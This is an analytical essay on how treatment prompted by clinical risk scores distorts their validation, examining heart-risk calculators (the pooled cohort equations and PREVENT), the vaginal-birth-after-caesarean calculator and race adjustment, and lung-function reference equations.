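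Developers could also model the treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that this can replace a holdout set in complex settings, because nobody can say how far a score influenced each decision. Chislett and colleagues add that most UK health records do not capture all the actions that doctors take in response to a score. These are strong objections if the aim is to estimate risk under care without the rule. Estimating untreated risk is less demanding, because the developers need to know who was treated and what led to the decision, but not how much the score influenced it. That may be feasible for aspirin in pregnancy. For SPARRA, there is no single treatment to model, because a GP might change a prescription, arrange a visit or watch someone more closely.

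A hospital could also fix the treatment policy in advance, so that every score leads to a specified action. Liley and colleagues show in their 2021 paper on refitting that this lets analysts work out how the action changed the patients and then estimate the risk without bias, if the unrecorded characteristics don't matter. But a fixed policy stops doctors from using their judgement, and could bring the score under medical-device rules.

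Records from before deployment are free of the rule's influence, but they get older every year. SPARRA's developers would have to go back to before version 3, and even then earlier versions already covered up to 30% of the population. Even the data behind a first version may reflect treatment given to people thought to be at risk. Some women in the original ASPRE data may have taken aspirin because their doctors were already worried about them.

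Combining old and new records doesn't solve the problem unless analysts also know the treatment's effect. As in an audit, a lower event rate could result from a lower untreated risk or a better treatment.

The easiest time to collect records made without the rule is when the rule is first introduced. Chislett and colleagues mention a Welsh trial in which practices began using a score for emergency admissions at different times, in random order. Practices that start late in such a trial provide up-to-date records made without the rule, and researchers do not have to take a score away from anyone who already has one.

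## Heart-risk calculators: treatment that hides the risk it was given for

In 2013 two US heart organisations, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, published the pooled cohort equations to help doctors decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The equations estimate a person's chance of a first heart attack, stroke or death from coronary heart disease within ten years. Goff, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2014), in *2013 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Assessment of Cardiovascular Risk*, set out four formulas, one each for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. The inputs are age, total and HDL ("good") cholesterol, smoking, diabetes, systolic blood pressure and whether the patient takes drugs to lower that pressure.

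Race determines which formula the calculator uses, so its effect varies with the patient's other characteristics. Goff and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old non-smoker without diabetes, with a total cholesterol of 213 and a blood pressure of 120. The calculated risk is 2.1% for a White woman, 3.0% for a Black woman, 5.3% for a White man and 6.1% for a Black man. For patients who are neither Black nor White, doctors could use the White formulas, which might overstate the risk for Hispanic and Asian Americans.

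Under the 2018 cholesterol guideline, doctors recommended a statin at a ten-year risk of 7.5% and considered one from 5%. People with diabetes or very high cholesterol qualified whatever their score. A score of 10% also led to drug treatment for people whose blood pressure was only slightly raised. As Goff and colleagues acknowledged, nobody had run a randomised trial to test whether using such a score to choose patients prevents heart attacks.

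### How much of the overprediction comes from statins

Critics soon reported that the scores were too high. According to *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort*, Ridker and Cook found that the equations overestimated risk by 75–150% in three large groups of patients. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* reports that the equations predicted too many events among US veterans in all four combinations of race and sex.

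Treatment could explain some of this, because it can make even a correct rule seem to overpredict. If 60% of a group with a 10% untreated risk start a statin soon after the score, and it cuts their risk by a quarter, the observed risk is 8.5%. Starting treatment later in the ten years distorts the figure less, because people who start late get less protection.

*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem in 193,885 members of a Californian health plan. None had diabetes or had recently taken a statin when follow-up began in 2013, but 48.8% filled at least one statin prescription over the next ten years. The table compares the pooled cohort equations' predictions with what happened.

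| Score at the start | Average prediction | Observed, everyone | Observed, no statin | Observed, some statin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to under 7.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 7.5% to under 10% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| 10% or more | 16.8% | 8.0% | 13.3% | 6.0% |

At face value, treatment accounts for nearly all the overprediction in the two lower bands. In the top band, the overprediction is 8.8 percentage points for everyone and 3.7 for people without statins, so treatment would account for a bit more than half of it.

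These shares are almost certainly too high. People who took a statin had 55–64% fewer events than people with similar scores who didn't, whereas in trials the drug cut events by about 25%. Only 11.3% of the statin group had the drug for more than 80% of the follow-up, so the true effect should have been smaller still. Lee and colleagues point out that doctors did not choose at random whom to treat. They also sorted people by what happened later. A man who had a heart attack in the first year, before anyone prescribed a statin, counts as untreated. To count as treated, a man who started a statin in the sixth year must have gone five years without an event. This immortal time bias makes untreated people look worse off than they were and treated people look better off.

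A rough calculation avoids the sorting. The event counts imply that about 73% of people in the top band filled a statin prescription. If they had all taken the drug from the first day and it had cut their risk by 25%, the band's untreated risk would have been about 9.8%. That would explain about a fifth of the gap between the observed 8.0% and the predicted 16.8%. A 40% cut, which is a generous assumption, would put the untreated risk at 11.3% and still leave more than 60% of the gap. Statins therefore probably explain a minority of the overprediction among high scorers.

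British data also suggest a modest effect. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, analysed the records of 1.68 million people, about 14% of whom started a statin. They fitted one model that ignored these later starts and another that accounted for them, using the 25% reduction in risk found in trials. For 65-year-old men, the average ten-year risk was 17.3% with the first model and 18.5% with the second. Switching models moved few people across the British treatment threshold of 10%. The effect should be larger in California, where the share of people who started a statin was more than three times as high, but it is probably still too small to explain why a rule would predict twice as many events as occur.

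The remaining causes are harder to separate. The pooled cohort equations came from five long-running studies, and since then fewer Americans smoke, cholesterol has fallen and more people take blood-pressure drugs. Some of those people were prescribed the drugs because of a risk score, and the calculation for statins leaves out that effect.

### PREVENT and what it predicts

The American Heart Association's replacement, PREVENT, appeared in 2023. *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease* (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023) describes its development and validation in 46 datasets covering 6.6 million US adults aged 30 to 79. Some datasets came from research studies and others from electronic medical records. PREVENT estimates the risk of heart failure, as well as heart attacks and strokes, over ten and 30 years. It drops race, keeps the other older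 predictors, and adds kidney function and statin use. Doctors can also enter a measure of blood sugar, a urine test result and an index of deprivation for the patient's zip code.

The developers decided to leave race out before fitting any model. They checked calibration by group, using the slope of a line that relates observed risk to predicted risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and for Black adults it was 1.11, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.24. Observed risk therefore rose slightly faster than predicted risk, though the interval is wide. The slope also can't show whether all the predictions are too high or too low by the same amount.

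Later studies mostly favour PREVENT over the older rule. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) found that PREVENT did better overall and within racial and ethnic groups in 361,778 primary care patients. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found better discrimination and calibration for fatal events in a national sample. But these studies tested predictions of risk under current care, not of the risk patients would face without treatment.

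Many people in PREVENT's development data were receiving treatment. The records date from 1992 to 2017, so the pooled cohort equations could have influenced only the later ones. For most of that time doctors followed earlier guidelines, which also recommended treating people with high scores. Khan and colleagues attribute PREVENT's lower estimates to lower risk in recent populations, an adjustment for deaths from other causes, and the inclusion of statin use as a predictor.

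That predictor accounts for statins people were taking on the day of the score, but not for statins they started afterwards. When a doctor enters "no statin", PREVENT therefore gives an average risk over people who never took one and people who started a month or five years later, as a naive refit would.

The Californian results are what one would expect from such a model. Among people with a PREVENT score of 10% or more, the average predicted risk was 12.0% and the observed risk was 11.6%, so the model looks very accurate. But among those who didn't take a statin, the predicted risk was 12.1% and the observed risk was 17.5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that relying on PREVENT alone could lead to undertreatment, and that the pooled cohort equations estimate untreated risk more closely.

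The direction of the error is convincing, but the 17.5% figure has the same immortal time bias as before. About 71% of this band took a statin. If they had all started on the first day and it had cut their risk by 25%, the untreated risk would have been about 14%, and PREVENT would be too low by two percentage points rather than five. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* found an error in the same direction in British records, where fewer than 6% of people started a statin. A model that did not account for these later starts underestimated risk for people who stayed untreated, and weighting almost eliminated the error.

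### New thresholds

If a score is too low by the same proportion for everyone, a lower threshold can compensate. The 2026 US guideline on cholesterol lowered its thresholds when it adopted PREVENT. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), a short version for clinicians, gives four categories of ten-year risk: low (under 3%), borderline (3% to under 5%), intermediate (5% to under 10%) and high (10% or more). Previously, the borderline category began at 5% and the intermediate category at 7.5%.

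According to Guideline Central, the reasons for the change were that PREVENT's estimates are 40–50% lower than those of the old equations, and that trials show statins do more good than harm from a ten-year risk of about 3%. A 3% threshold with PREVENT also selects about as many people as a 5% threshold with the old equations. None of the stated reasons concerned treatment drop-in.

The lower thresholds probably make up for most of the distortion anyway. In California, about 40% of people with PREVENT scores below 5% later took a statin, compared with 71% of those at 10% or more. If statins cut risk by 25% from the first day, they would have lowered the average risk by at most 10% in the lowest band and 18% in the highest. High scores are therefore understated slightly more than low ones, but people with high scores are well above the threshold in any case.

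The guideline's stronger recommendation (class 1) applies from a ten-year risk of 5%. Its weaker recommendation (class 2) applies from 3%, and also covers people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10% or whose LDL ("bad") cholesterol is 160–189. The 2025 US blood pressure guideline also uses PREVENT, as Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues (2026) report in *Shifting Thresholds*.

### Projected changes in treatment

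Researchers have estimated the effects of the switch by applying both sets of equations to people in a national health survey. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT*, did this before the thresholds changed, and Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, did it for the new guideline. Both counted people who already take a statin or would be advised to start one. The last two columns show the change in the share of each group, in percentage points.

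| Change | All adults | Black adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT with the old 7.5% threshold | −14.3 million | −9.9 | −8.0 |
| 2026 guideline, class 1 | −3.0 million | −4.3 | −1.5 |
| 2026 guideline, class 2 | +20.8 million | +6.2 | +12.5 |

Other estimates are similar. The American College of Cardiology's *ASCVD Risk Estimates Using the PREVENT Equations* (2024) puts the drop in statin eligibility at 17.3 million people under the old threshold. Its *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) puts the gain at nearly 25 million under the new guideline.

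The class 1 figure is a net result, since replacing the equations removes 10.4 million people and lowering the threshold brings back 7.4 million. The class 2 increase comes mostly from people who qualify on 30-year risk, as most people aged 40 to 59 now do. The total therefore depends more on the threshold and time span than on the equations, and a doctor who acts only on class 1 recommendations will treat far fewer people than one who also follows class 2.

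Diao, Shi and colleagues also projected 107,000 extra heart attacks and strokes over ten years if PREVENT had replaced the old equations and the treatment thresholds had stayed the same. They assumed that about 40% of people recommended a statin take one, as they do now, and multiplied each person's PREVENT risk by the benefit of the treatment they would lose. If PREVENT understates untreated risk by 10%, the projection is also about 10% too low. They also assumed that statins cause diabetes in 1% of users over ten years, which implies about 58,000 fewer cases of diabetes with fewer people treated. The 107,000 figure does not apply to the 2026 guideline, which uses different thresholds.

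These figures are estimates made by applying a set of rules to survey participants' risk factors, not counts of prescriptions written after the switch. The guideline is too recent for anyone to know its effect on ten-year outcomes. Researchers have measured actual statin use and found that many people who qualify for a statin don't take one, and that Black and Hispanic adults are less likely than White adults to take one at every level of risk.

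### The case for keeping race

The disproportionate loss among Black adults probably reflects the removal of race, according to Diao, Buckley and colleagues, who warn that gaps in treatment may widen. This is a particular case of a general argument for keeping race in a risk model. If $x$ stands for a patient's other risk factors and $R$ for race, a calibrated race-free rule predicts

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_r \Pr(R=r\mid x)\,\Pr(Y=1\mid x,R=r)$$

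The race-free rule's estimate is an average of the groups' risks, weighted by their sizes, so the largest group influences it most. Suppose that among people with the same risk factors, 10% belong to a group with a 6% untreated risk and 90% to a group with a 4% risk. The rule gives everyone an estimate of 4.2%, which is calibrated overall but almost a third too low for the smaller group. If the threshold for a statin is 5%, the rule recommends one to nobody, whereas a rule that included race would have recommended one to the smaller group.

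A doctor who wants the best result for each patient will do at least as well, on average, with a more accurate estimate of untreated risk. This is true even if race isn't biological and no one knows why the risks differ. Leaving race out to be fair to a group may therefore mean fewer of its members get a drug that would help them.

One answer is that the gain may be small. A person's treatment changes only if the two predictions fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and near the threshold the benefits and drawbacks of treatment are almost equal. In the example, statins would prevent 15 events per 1,000 people in the smaller group. But a threshold of 5% implies that the side effects, cost and bother of treating 1,000 people are as bad as 12.5 events, so the net loss from not treating them is equivalent to only 2.5 events. This answer depends on the threshold being right. If the right threshold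 is 3%, the drawbacks are equivalent to only 7.5 events and the net loss is three times as large.

Race makes no difference at the 7.5% threshold for the 55-year-old patient in the 2013 guideline, because all four scores are below it. Some of the recommendations that Black adults lose were also probably mistaken. In the study of veterans, 13.6% of Black men had scores high enough for a statin under the pooled cohort equations but not under a model fitted to the veterans. However, any statins the veterans took would have lowered that model's scores, unless the analysis allowed for them.

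A more fundamental objection is that race may be a proxy for unequal care. Suppose Black and White patients have the same untreated risk of 10%, but 60% of the White patients and 30% of the Black patients take a statin that cuts their risk by a quarter. The observed risks are then 8.5% for White patients and 9.25% for Black patients. A model that includes race would give Black patients a higher score, although the groups differ only in that doctors treated a smaller share of Black patients. Khan and colleagues add that including race can make differences that society could change seem biological and fixed, and can encourage doctors to treat patients differently by race.

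Defenders of race terms can reply that a patient whose untreated risk is higher because of poverty or discrimination still benefits more from a statin. That seems right, but the argument fails when the difference comes from the treatment itself, as in the example with equal untreated risks. Ordinary records mix the two kinds of difference, so anyone arguing for a race term on grounds of accuracy first has to correct for differences in treatment.

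Better predictors might make the dispute unnecessary. Khan and colleagues cite a study in which neighbourhood, income, behaviour and psychological factors explained nearly all the excess risk of diabetes among Black participants. PREVENT is still far from measuring these factors. Its deprivation index is optional and describes the zip code rather than the individual. In California, the version of PREVENT with the index and two extra laboratory tests had the same AUC as the basic version (0.723), and it underestimated risk by more than the basic version did among people not taking statins.

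Recorded race can be a crude predictor too. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups, a study of 542,848 adults, found that PREVENT predicted well overall but unevenly across Asian ethnic groups, and called for models that account for these differences. Khan and colleagues expect PREVENT to underestimate risk in South Asian adults in particular. A single term for "Asian" would not fix that, because it would give South Asian patients the same adjustment as all other Asian patients.

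## The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean: advice that decides who is observed

A statin can prevent the heart attack that a risk score predicted, but the patient's record still shows whether one occurred. By contrast, when a low score from the birth calculator leads to a scheduled caesarean, the record doesn't show whether the woman could have given birth vaginally.

*Maternal and neonatal characteristics associated with clinical outcomes of TOLAC* covers 4.9 million US women with an earlier caesarean who gave birth between 2012 and 2020. Only 17.7% of them attempted labour, and 28.3% of those attempts ended in an unplanned caesarean. The data cannot show how labour would have ended for the women who did not attempt it. The calculator accounts for only some of these missing outcomes, because many women prefer a scheduled caesarean and many hospitals offer nothing else.

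### The 2007 calculator and its cutoff

The Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a group of research hospitals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, published the calculator in 2007. The Network fitted the formula only to data from women who had attempted labour. Black and Hispanic women got scores about 5 to 15 percentage points lower than White women with the same clinical details.

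*Why Equitable Access to Vaginal Birth Requires Abolition of Race-Based Medicine* (Rubashkin, 2022) reports that the US rate of vaginal birth after caesarean fell from 28.3% in 1996 to 9.2% in 2004. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) had recommended that hospitals offering it keep a surgical team "immediately available", which many could not do. In 2010 the National Institutes of Health made raising the rate a priority. In theory, a calculator could help by identifying women with a good chance of vaginal birth who would otherwise schedule another caesarean.

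The 60% cutoff is based on a doubled rate of complications in a follow-up study by the network. Among low scorers, the mother or baby had complications in 3.1% of attempted labours and 1.5% of scheduled caesareans, a difference of 16 cases per 1,000 women. The study was not randomised. The network and ACOG suggested that a scheduled operation could be safer for women scoring below 60% or 70%.

A single cutoff may also suit some women better than others. Attanasio, Goff and colleagues (2025), in *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode*, studied 72,836 Massachusetts births from 2012 to 2021. After adjustment, 1.06% of Black women who had a planned caesarean had severe complications, compared with 0.50% of those who gave birth vaginally. For White women the figures were almost equal, at 0.59% and 0.58%. However, a woman can choose only to attempt a vaginal birth, and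 the attempt may end in an unplanned caesarean, after which the odds of severe complications were three times those after a vaginal birth. Attempts overall had a significantly higher rate of severe complications than planned caesareans only among White women. Illnesses that the adjustment missed may explain some of these differences, but the results are a reason to doubt that the 60% cutoff marks the same balance of risks for everyone.

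### How records come to agree with the score

Let $x$ be a woman's recorded characteristics, $T=1$ if she attempts labour and $Y=1$ if she gives birth vaginally. The calculator estimates

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid x,\ T=1)$$

which is the success rate among similar women who attempted labour. A woman deciding what to do needs the chance that she would succeed if she tried. The two are equal only if women who attempt labour have the same prospects as women with the same $x$ who don't.

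Selection can produce a race coefficient even when race does not affect anyone's chances. In this invented example, two groups have identical prospects, but more women with poor prospects attempt labour in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Women with an 80% chance | 100 | 100 |
| Women with a 40% chance | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts among those with an 80% chance | 40 | 40 |
| Attempts among those with a 40% chance | 15 | 35 |
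| Vaginal births | 38 | 46 |
| Success rate among attempts | 69% | 61% |
| Success rate if everyone had attempted | 60% | 60% |

If the calculator's inputs don't distinguish good prospects from poor ones, a regression on these attempts gives group B a coefficient of −0.34, about half the size of the calculator's published coefficient for Black women. Massachusetts shows a similar pattern: 38.4% of Black women attempted labour and about 60% of their attempts succeeded, compared with 27.5% and about 67% for White women. Rubashkin cites a survey in which 75% of Black women preferred a vaginal birth, compared with 43% of White women. If women with a strong preference attempt labour despite weaker prospects, their group's success rate will be lower. Nobody knows how much of the real gap arose this way.

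Obstetricians also influence the outcome after labour begins, because they help decide when to stop waiting and operate. Suppose that of every 100 women, 60 will give birth vaginally quickly, 20 will do so if given more time, and 20 need a caesarean. If the women are given a score of 80%, their obstetricians wait, and 80 give birth vaginally. If the same women are given a score of 60%, their obstetricians operate sooner, and 60 give birth vaginally. Either score would be perfectly calibrated.

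There is some evidence that race affects this decision. Among healthy first-time mothers, Carlson and colleagues found that those who appeared White had lower odds of an unplanned caesarean than Black or Hispanic women, after adjustment for clinical factors. These women had no earlier caesarean, so the birth calculator could not have caused this difference. A related calculator, which predicts caesareans during induced labour, may have changed the outcome it predicts. In *Maternal Morbidity and Birth Satisfaction After Implementation of a Validated Calculator*, Hamm, McCoy and colleagues (2020) studied 1,610 women and found that the caesarean rate was eight percentage points lower when staff used the calculator. Other changes in care could have contributed to the fall.

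Bervell, Hsiao and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Elimination of Race from VBAC Calculators*, written for the New York City health department, that including race can create a self-fulfilling prophecy. A pessimistic score could lead clinicians to operate early, and the attempt at vaginal birth would then be recorded as a failure.

### Evidence that the score steered care

The interview study by Rubashkin and colleagues is the most detailed account of how clinics used the number. The researchers interviewed 12 obstetricians and five midwives as well as the patients, and recorded 14 prenatal visits. In addition to the site with the 63% cutoff, they found hospitals where trainees had to calculate a score for every eligible patient. Patients did not always know about the score. Chloe (a pseudonym), a Black woman who scored 25%, asked about a vaginal birth and was told that the clinic would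 schedule her caesarean. Her obstetrician listed the reasons, which were her weight, race and age, only after she pressed for them.

The study provides little evidence of how often this happened. Of the 31 patients, 28 came from northern California, where neither hospital used a cutoff. The researchers also chose patients to cover a range of scores, and 23 of the 31 attempted labour, a far higher share than in the country as a whole. The paper states that the calculator led to fewer attempts among racially minoritised patients, but the study's design can't establish that. The study does show convincingly how a clinic can use a prediction to refuse to let a patient attempt labour.

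In a national survey of midwives that Rubashkin and colleagues cite, 40% said that the physicians they worked with required the calculator, and 21% reported the use of cutoffs to discourage or prohibit attempts at vaginal birth.

*Quality Initiative to Reduce Failed Trial of Labor after Cesarean* (2022) measured what happened when one academic hospital made the score part of its standard counselling in 2019.

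| | Before (2016–2018) | After (January 2019–April 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Inductions among women scoring below 60% | 45 of 267 (17%) | 6 of 125 (5%) |
| Attempts that failed | 107 of 329 (33%) | 32 of 143 (22%) |
| Vaginal births among all eligible women | 222 of 693 (32%) | 111 of 326 (34%) |

This is fairly good evidence that the score influenced care, and it may have improved it. Fewer women went through labour only to have a caesarean, and the overall rate of vaginal birth didn't fall. But the comparison was not randomised, and a smaller share of women in the later group had a history of stalled labour (40% against 48%), which would itself improve the results.

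The programme also shows how selection can mislead an auditor. The success rate among women who attempted labour rose from 67% to 78%, while the share of all eligible women who gave birth vaginally hardly changed. The rise could be entirely due to fewer women with poor prospects attempting labour. If the low scorers who still attempted it were the ones most likely to succeed, the calculator would also appear to underestimate low scorers' chances when checked against the hospital's new records.

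Another study, *MFMU TOLAC Calculator* (2022), examined whether success depended on clinicians knowing the score. It reviewed 204 attempts at one hospital, where staff had calculated a score on admission for 79 women. The success rate was 78.5% with a score and 70.9% without, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.316). The abstract may have swapped these rates, since the lower one, given as 70.89%, matches 56 of the 79 women with a score but no whole number of the 125 without one.

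Either way, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten points. It included only women who attempted labour, so it can't show whether other women decided against trying because of their scores. It gives some evidence on whether a score changes what happens during labour, but the comparison is rough because the women with scores were heavier and fewer of them had already had a vaginal birth after a caesarean.

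### The 2021 replacement

In 2021 the MFMU Network published a new version that left out race and ethnicity and added chronic hypertension treated with medication. The data still come from women who attempted labour at the network's hospitals between 1999 and 2002, according to the calculator's web page, *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*. The new version's AUC was 0.75, the same as the old one's, and its calibration was excellent.

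The records predate the 2007 calculator, so this was not naive refitting. But they were about 20 years old and came from a time when hospitals were becoming much more reluctant to allow labour.

Refitting the calculator completely fixed one problem, because two women with the same clinical facts now get the same score and an obstetrician no longer has to decide whether someone like Beatriz is Hispanic or White.

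Refitting the calculator without race could not supply the outcomes of women who never attempted labour. In the invented example, a race-free rule would pool the two groups and give everyone a 65% chance of success, because 84 of the 130 attempts succeeded. This removes the false difference between the groups, but the score is still too high for both, since 60% of each group would succeed if everyone tried. Refitting also cannot identify which recorded failures were labours that an obstetrician stopped too soon.

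The unchanged AUC doesn't prove that the race term had contributed nothing, because hypertension was added to the formula when race was removed. As with the race-free heart-risk calculator, good overall calibration could also conceal opposite errors in different groups, in this case scores that are too high for Black women and slightly too low for others. A score that is too high may encourage a woman to attempt a labour that ends in an unplanned caesarean, the most dangerous result. A score that is too low can prevent her from choosing to attempt labour at a clinic with a cutoff.

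Rubashkin objects that the new version still penalises women for the effects of racism, because discrimination and living conditions affect both body weight and blood pressure. Black and Hispanic women's scores could therefore still cluster at the low end. This is a strong objection to using the score to restrict who may attempt labour, but a weaker one to using it to inform a patient, since hypertension may lower her chance of a successful vaginal birth whatever caused it.

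The original evidence for the 60% cutoff also doesn't carry over to the new formula. The network compared complications among women who scored below 60% on the old version, and a different set of women score below 60% on the new one. Rubashkin and colleagues say that the finding may need checking with a race-free model. A student's conference abstract, *Race-Neutral Risk Calculator Still Disadvantages Black Patients*, reports that the new version reversed the recommendation for 118 of 282 patients whom the old one would have advised to attempt labour. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that a race-free formula doesn't necessarily raise scores.

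### Accuracy in later patients

*Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2023) tested both versions on 910 attempted vaginal births at an urban hospital between 2015 and 2018. The success rate was 73% overall and ranged from 61% for Black women to 81% for Asian women. The old version gave most of the Black and Hispanic women who gave birth vaginally a 35% to 65% chance of success, whereas the new one gave most of the women who succeeded, in every group, a chance above 65%. The study concludes that the old version underestimated Black and Hispanic women's chances.

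That may be true, but scores among successful women can't show it. A formula that gave everyone 90% would do even better on this test. Checking calibration requires counting the failures too. If 61% of Black women succeed, an average score well above 61% is too high for them. The same problem affects a review of 302 attempts that Bervell and colleagues cite. About 44% of the Black and Hispanic women who succeeded would have had an unfavourable score with race included, compared with about 10% to 12% without it.

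Nittur, Reyes and Marshall (2024), in *Validation of a new calculator for predicting success of vaginal birth*, tested the new version on women who attempted labour at an academic hospital from 2018 to 2020. They found that race did not significantly improve its ability to distinguish women who gave birth vaginally from those who did not. This supports the network's finding that removing race reduced that ability only slightly.

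Unlike the network's registry, these later records come from years when the old calculator was in wide use. If clinicians turned away most low-scoring Black women but accepted those with unusually good prospects, the women they accepted would succeed more often than their scores predicted. The old calculator would then appear to underestimate Black women's chances even if it had been right about the whole group. To judge how far this happened, an auditor would need to know how each hospital used the score.

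### Attempts and births after the change

In *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025) looked for an effect across the United States using an interrupted time series, which compares rates after a change with the earlier trend. They examined attempts and vaginal births overall and among Hispanic, Asian, Black and White women. The rate ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.04, where 1 means no change, and every 95% confidence interval included 1. A ratio of 1.04 would raise an attempt rate from 17.7% to 18.4%.

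Success rates still differed in the national data, where 77.2% of White women's attempts ended in a vaginal birth, compared with 75.0% for Hispanic women, 71.0% for Asian women and 67.0% for Black women.

In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts*, Foley, Blee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,905 births in a single health system between 2017 and 2024. They concluded that removing race from the calculator had increased attempts at vaginal birth among non-White patients, but their figures by group point to another explanation.

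| Share attempting labour | January 2017–January 2020 | February 2020–May 2021 | June 2021–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 27.9% | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Black | 46.7% | 48.6% | 59.0% |
| Hispanic | 43.5% | 34.9% | 53.6% |

Between the first and last periods, attempts at vaginal birth rose by about 12 percentage points among both Black and White women, and by 10 among Hispanic women. Removing a penalty that applied only to Black and Hispanic women should have raised attempts more among them than among White women. About half of the rise among White women also came before the new version of the calculator, so something else probably raised attempts in all three groups.

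The study is too small to rule out an extra effect for Black women. It included only about 100 of them in each of the two longer periods, so the difference between their rise and White women's is uncertain by roughly 15 points in either direction. The paper also has errors. One table appears to swap successful and failed attempts, and another gives a success rate of 49% for the first period, although the paper's odds ratio implies about 69%.

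Foley and colleagues also looked at why attempts ended in a caesarean. They highlight "maternal status", which includes exhaustion and a patient's wish to stop, but it was the reason for only 11 women, five of them Black. Concern about the baby's condition was much more common. Among failed attempts with one of the listed reasons, it accounted for 19 of 41 in Black women and 32 of 104 in White women. We can't tell from the records whether Black women's babies were in more danger or obstetricians were quicker to intervene.

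### Why so little changed

Strict use of the calculator may have been too rare to affect national figures. Suppose a fifth of Black women with an earlier caesarean attended clinics with cutoffs, the new version moved 15% of them above the cutoff, and a third of those then chose labour. The rate of attempted labour would rise by five percentage points at these clinics, but by only one among Black women nationally. From a starting rate of 20%, that would be a rate ratio of 1.05. The national study can't confidently exclude an effect of this size in every group, because an interval around 1.04 that includes 1 must extend to about 1.08 or beyond.

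Even when clinicians calculate a score, it may change nothing for patients who have already decided. Clinicians' old habits could also have delayed any effect. In *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*, Cron, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) surveyed clinicians at eight New York hospital campuses in 2022. Of the 125 who replied, 65% used a calculator, 23% didn't know that the network had removed race from its calculator, and 10% believed that race or ethnicity affected success. Only about a third of those invited replied, and they may have been better informed than the rest. Some clinicians interviewed by Rubashkin and colleagues were already entering every patient as White before the new version appeared, which would have spread any effect over several years.

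Causes outside the calculator seem more important. About half of rural US hospitals don't offer vaginal birth after caesarean, according to Rubashkin, and a higher score can't help a woman there. The national rate was also rising long before 2021. Chehab, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery*, found that it rose from 10.0% in 2011 to 14.7% in 2021, with increases in every racial and ethnic group. It grew fastest among Hispanic women, by 5.2% a year, although their scores carried almost the same penalty as Black women's. The penalty therefore doesn't easily explain why the rate grew more slowly among Black women (3.0% a year) than among White women (4.0%).

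In Massachusetts and in Foley and colleagues' health system, Black women attempted labour more often than White women even under the old version of the calculator, but their attempts succeeded less often. A new version could reduce the gap in success only if the old one had been affecting decisions during labour.

An interrupted time series also needs a date for the interruption, and this change had no single date. The network published the new formula in mid-2021, ACOG advised clinicians about it that December, and Nittur and colleagues date its release to May 2022. The pandemic was disrupting maternity care at around the same time. National rates also cannot separate clinics that enforced a cutoff from those that never used the calculator.

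The calculator was probably a barrier at some clinics but only a minor influence on the national rate. To test this, researchers would need to compare clinics that had cutoffs with clinics that didn't, before and after the switch to the new formula. Bervell and colleagues propose that hospitals track attempts, vaginal births and patients' experience of birth by race before and after they switch. Without a comparison group, such a study could mistake a general rise for an effect of the new formula, as Foley and colleagues seem to have done.

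A randomised trial would be easier to justify for this calculator than for most rules. Bioethicists regard both labour and a scheduled caesarean as reasonable, so a woman whose clinician didn't see her score would not lose a treatment known to be better for her. The trial could test whether showing clinicians the score changes how many women attempt labour, how soon obstetricians operate and how many mothers and babies have complications. If the clinics also dropped their cutoffs, some low-scoring women would attempt labour, and their births would show whether low scores were accurate for women like them.

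## Lung-function equations: a rule that defines the diagnosis

A lung-function equation determines which measurements count as abnormal, so checking it against the resulting diagnoses is circular. The machine stores every measurement, however, so the records don't have the gaps that the birth calculator's cutoffs left in clinics' records.

### How doctors read a breathing test

In spirometry, a patient breathes in fully and then blows out as hard and for as long as possible. The machine measures the total volume exhaled, called the forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume exhaled in the first second (FEV1). A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC suggests obstruction, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). If the ratio is normal but a volume is low, the lungs may be small or stiff (restriction), and doctors have to measure total lung capacity to confirm restriction.

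A reference equation supplies the expected value $M$ for healthy people of the same age, sex and height, along with their spread $S$ and a skewness $L$. In the 2012 equations, for which the European Respiratory Society published instructions, these combine into a z-score:

$$z=\frac{(\text{measured}/M)^L-1}{L\,S}$$

If $L$ is 1, $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the measured value and the expected one. The usual lower limit of normal is $z=-1.645$, chosen so that 5% of healthy people fall below it. Employers and disability programmes often use a percentage of the expected value instead, such as 70% or 80%.

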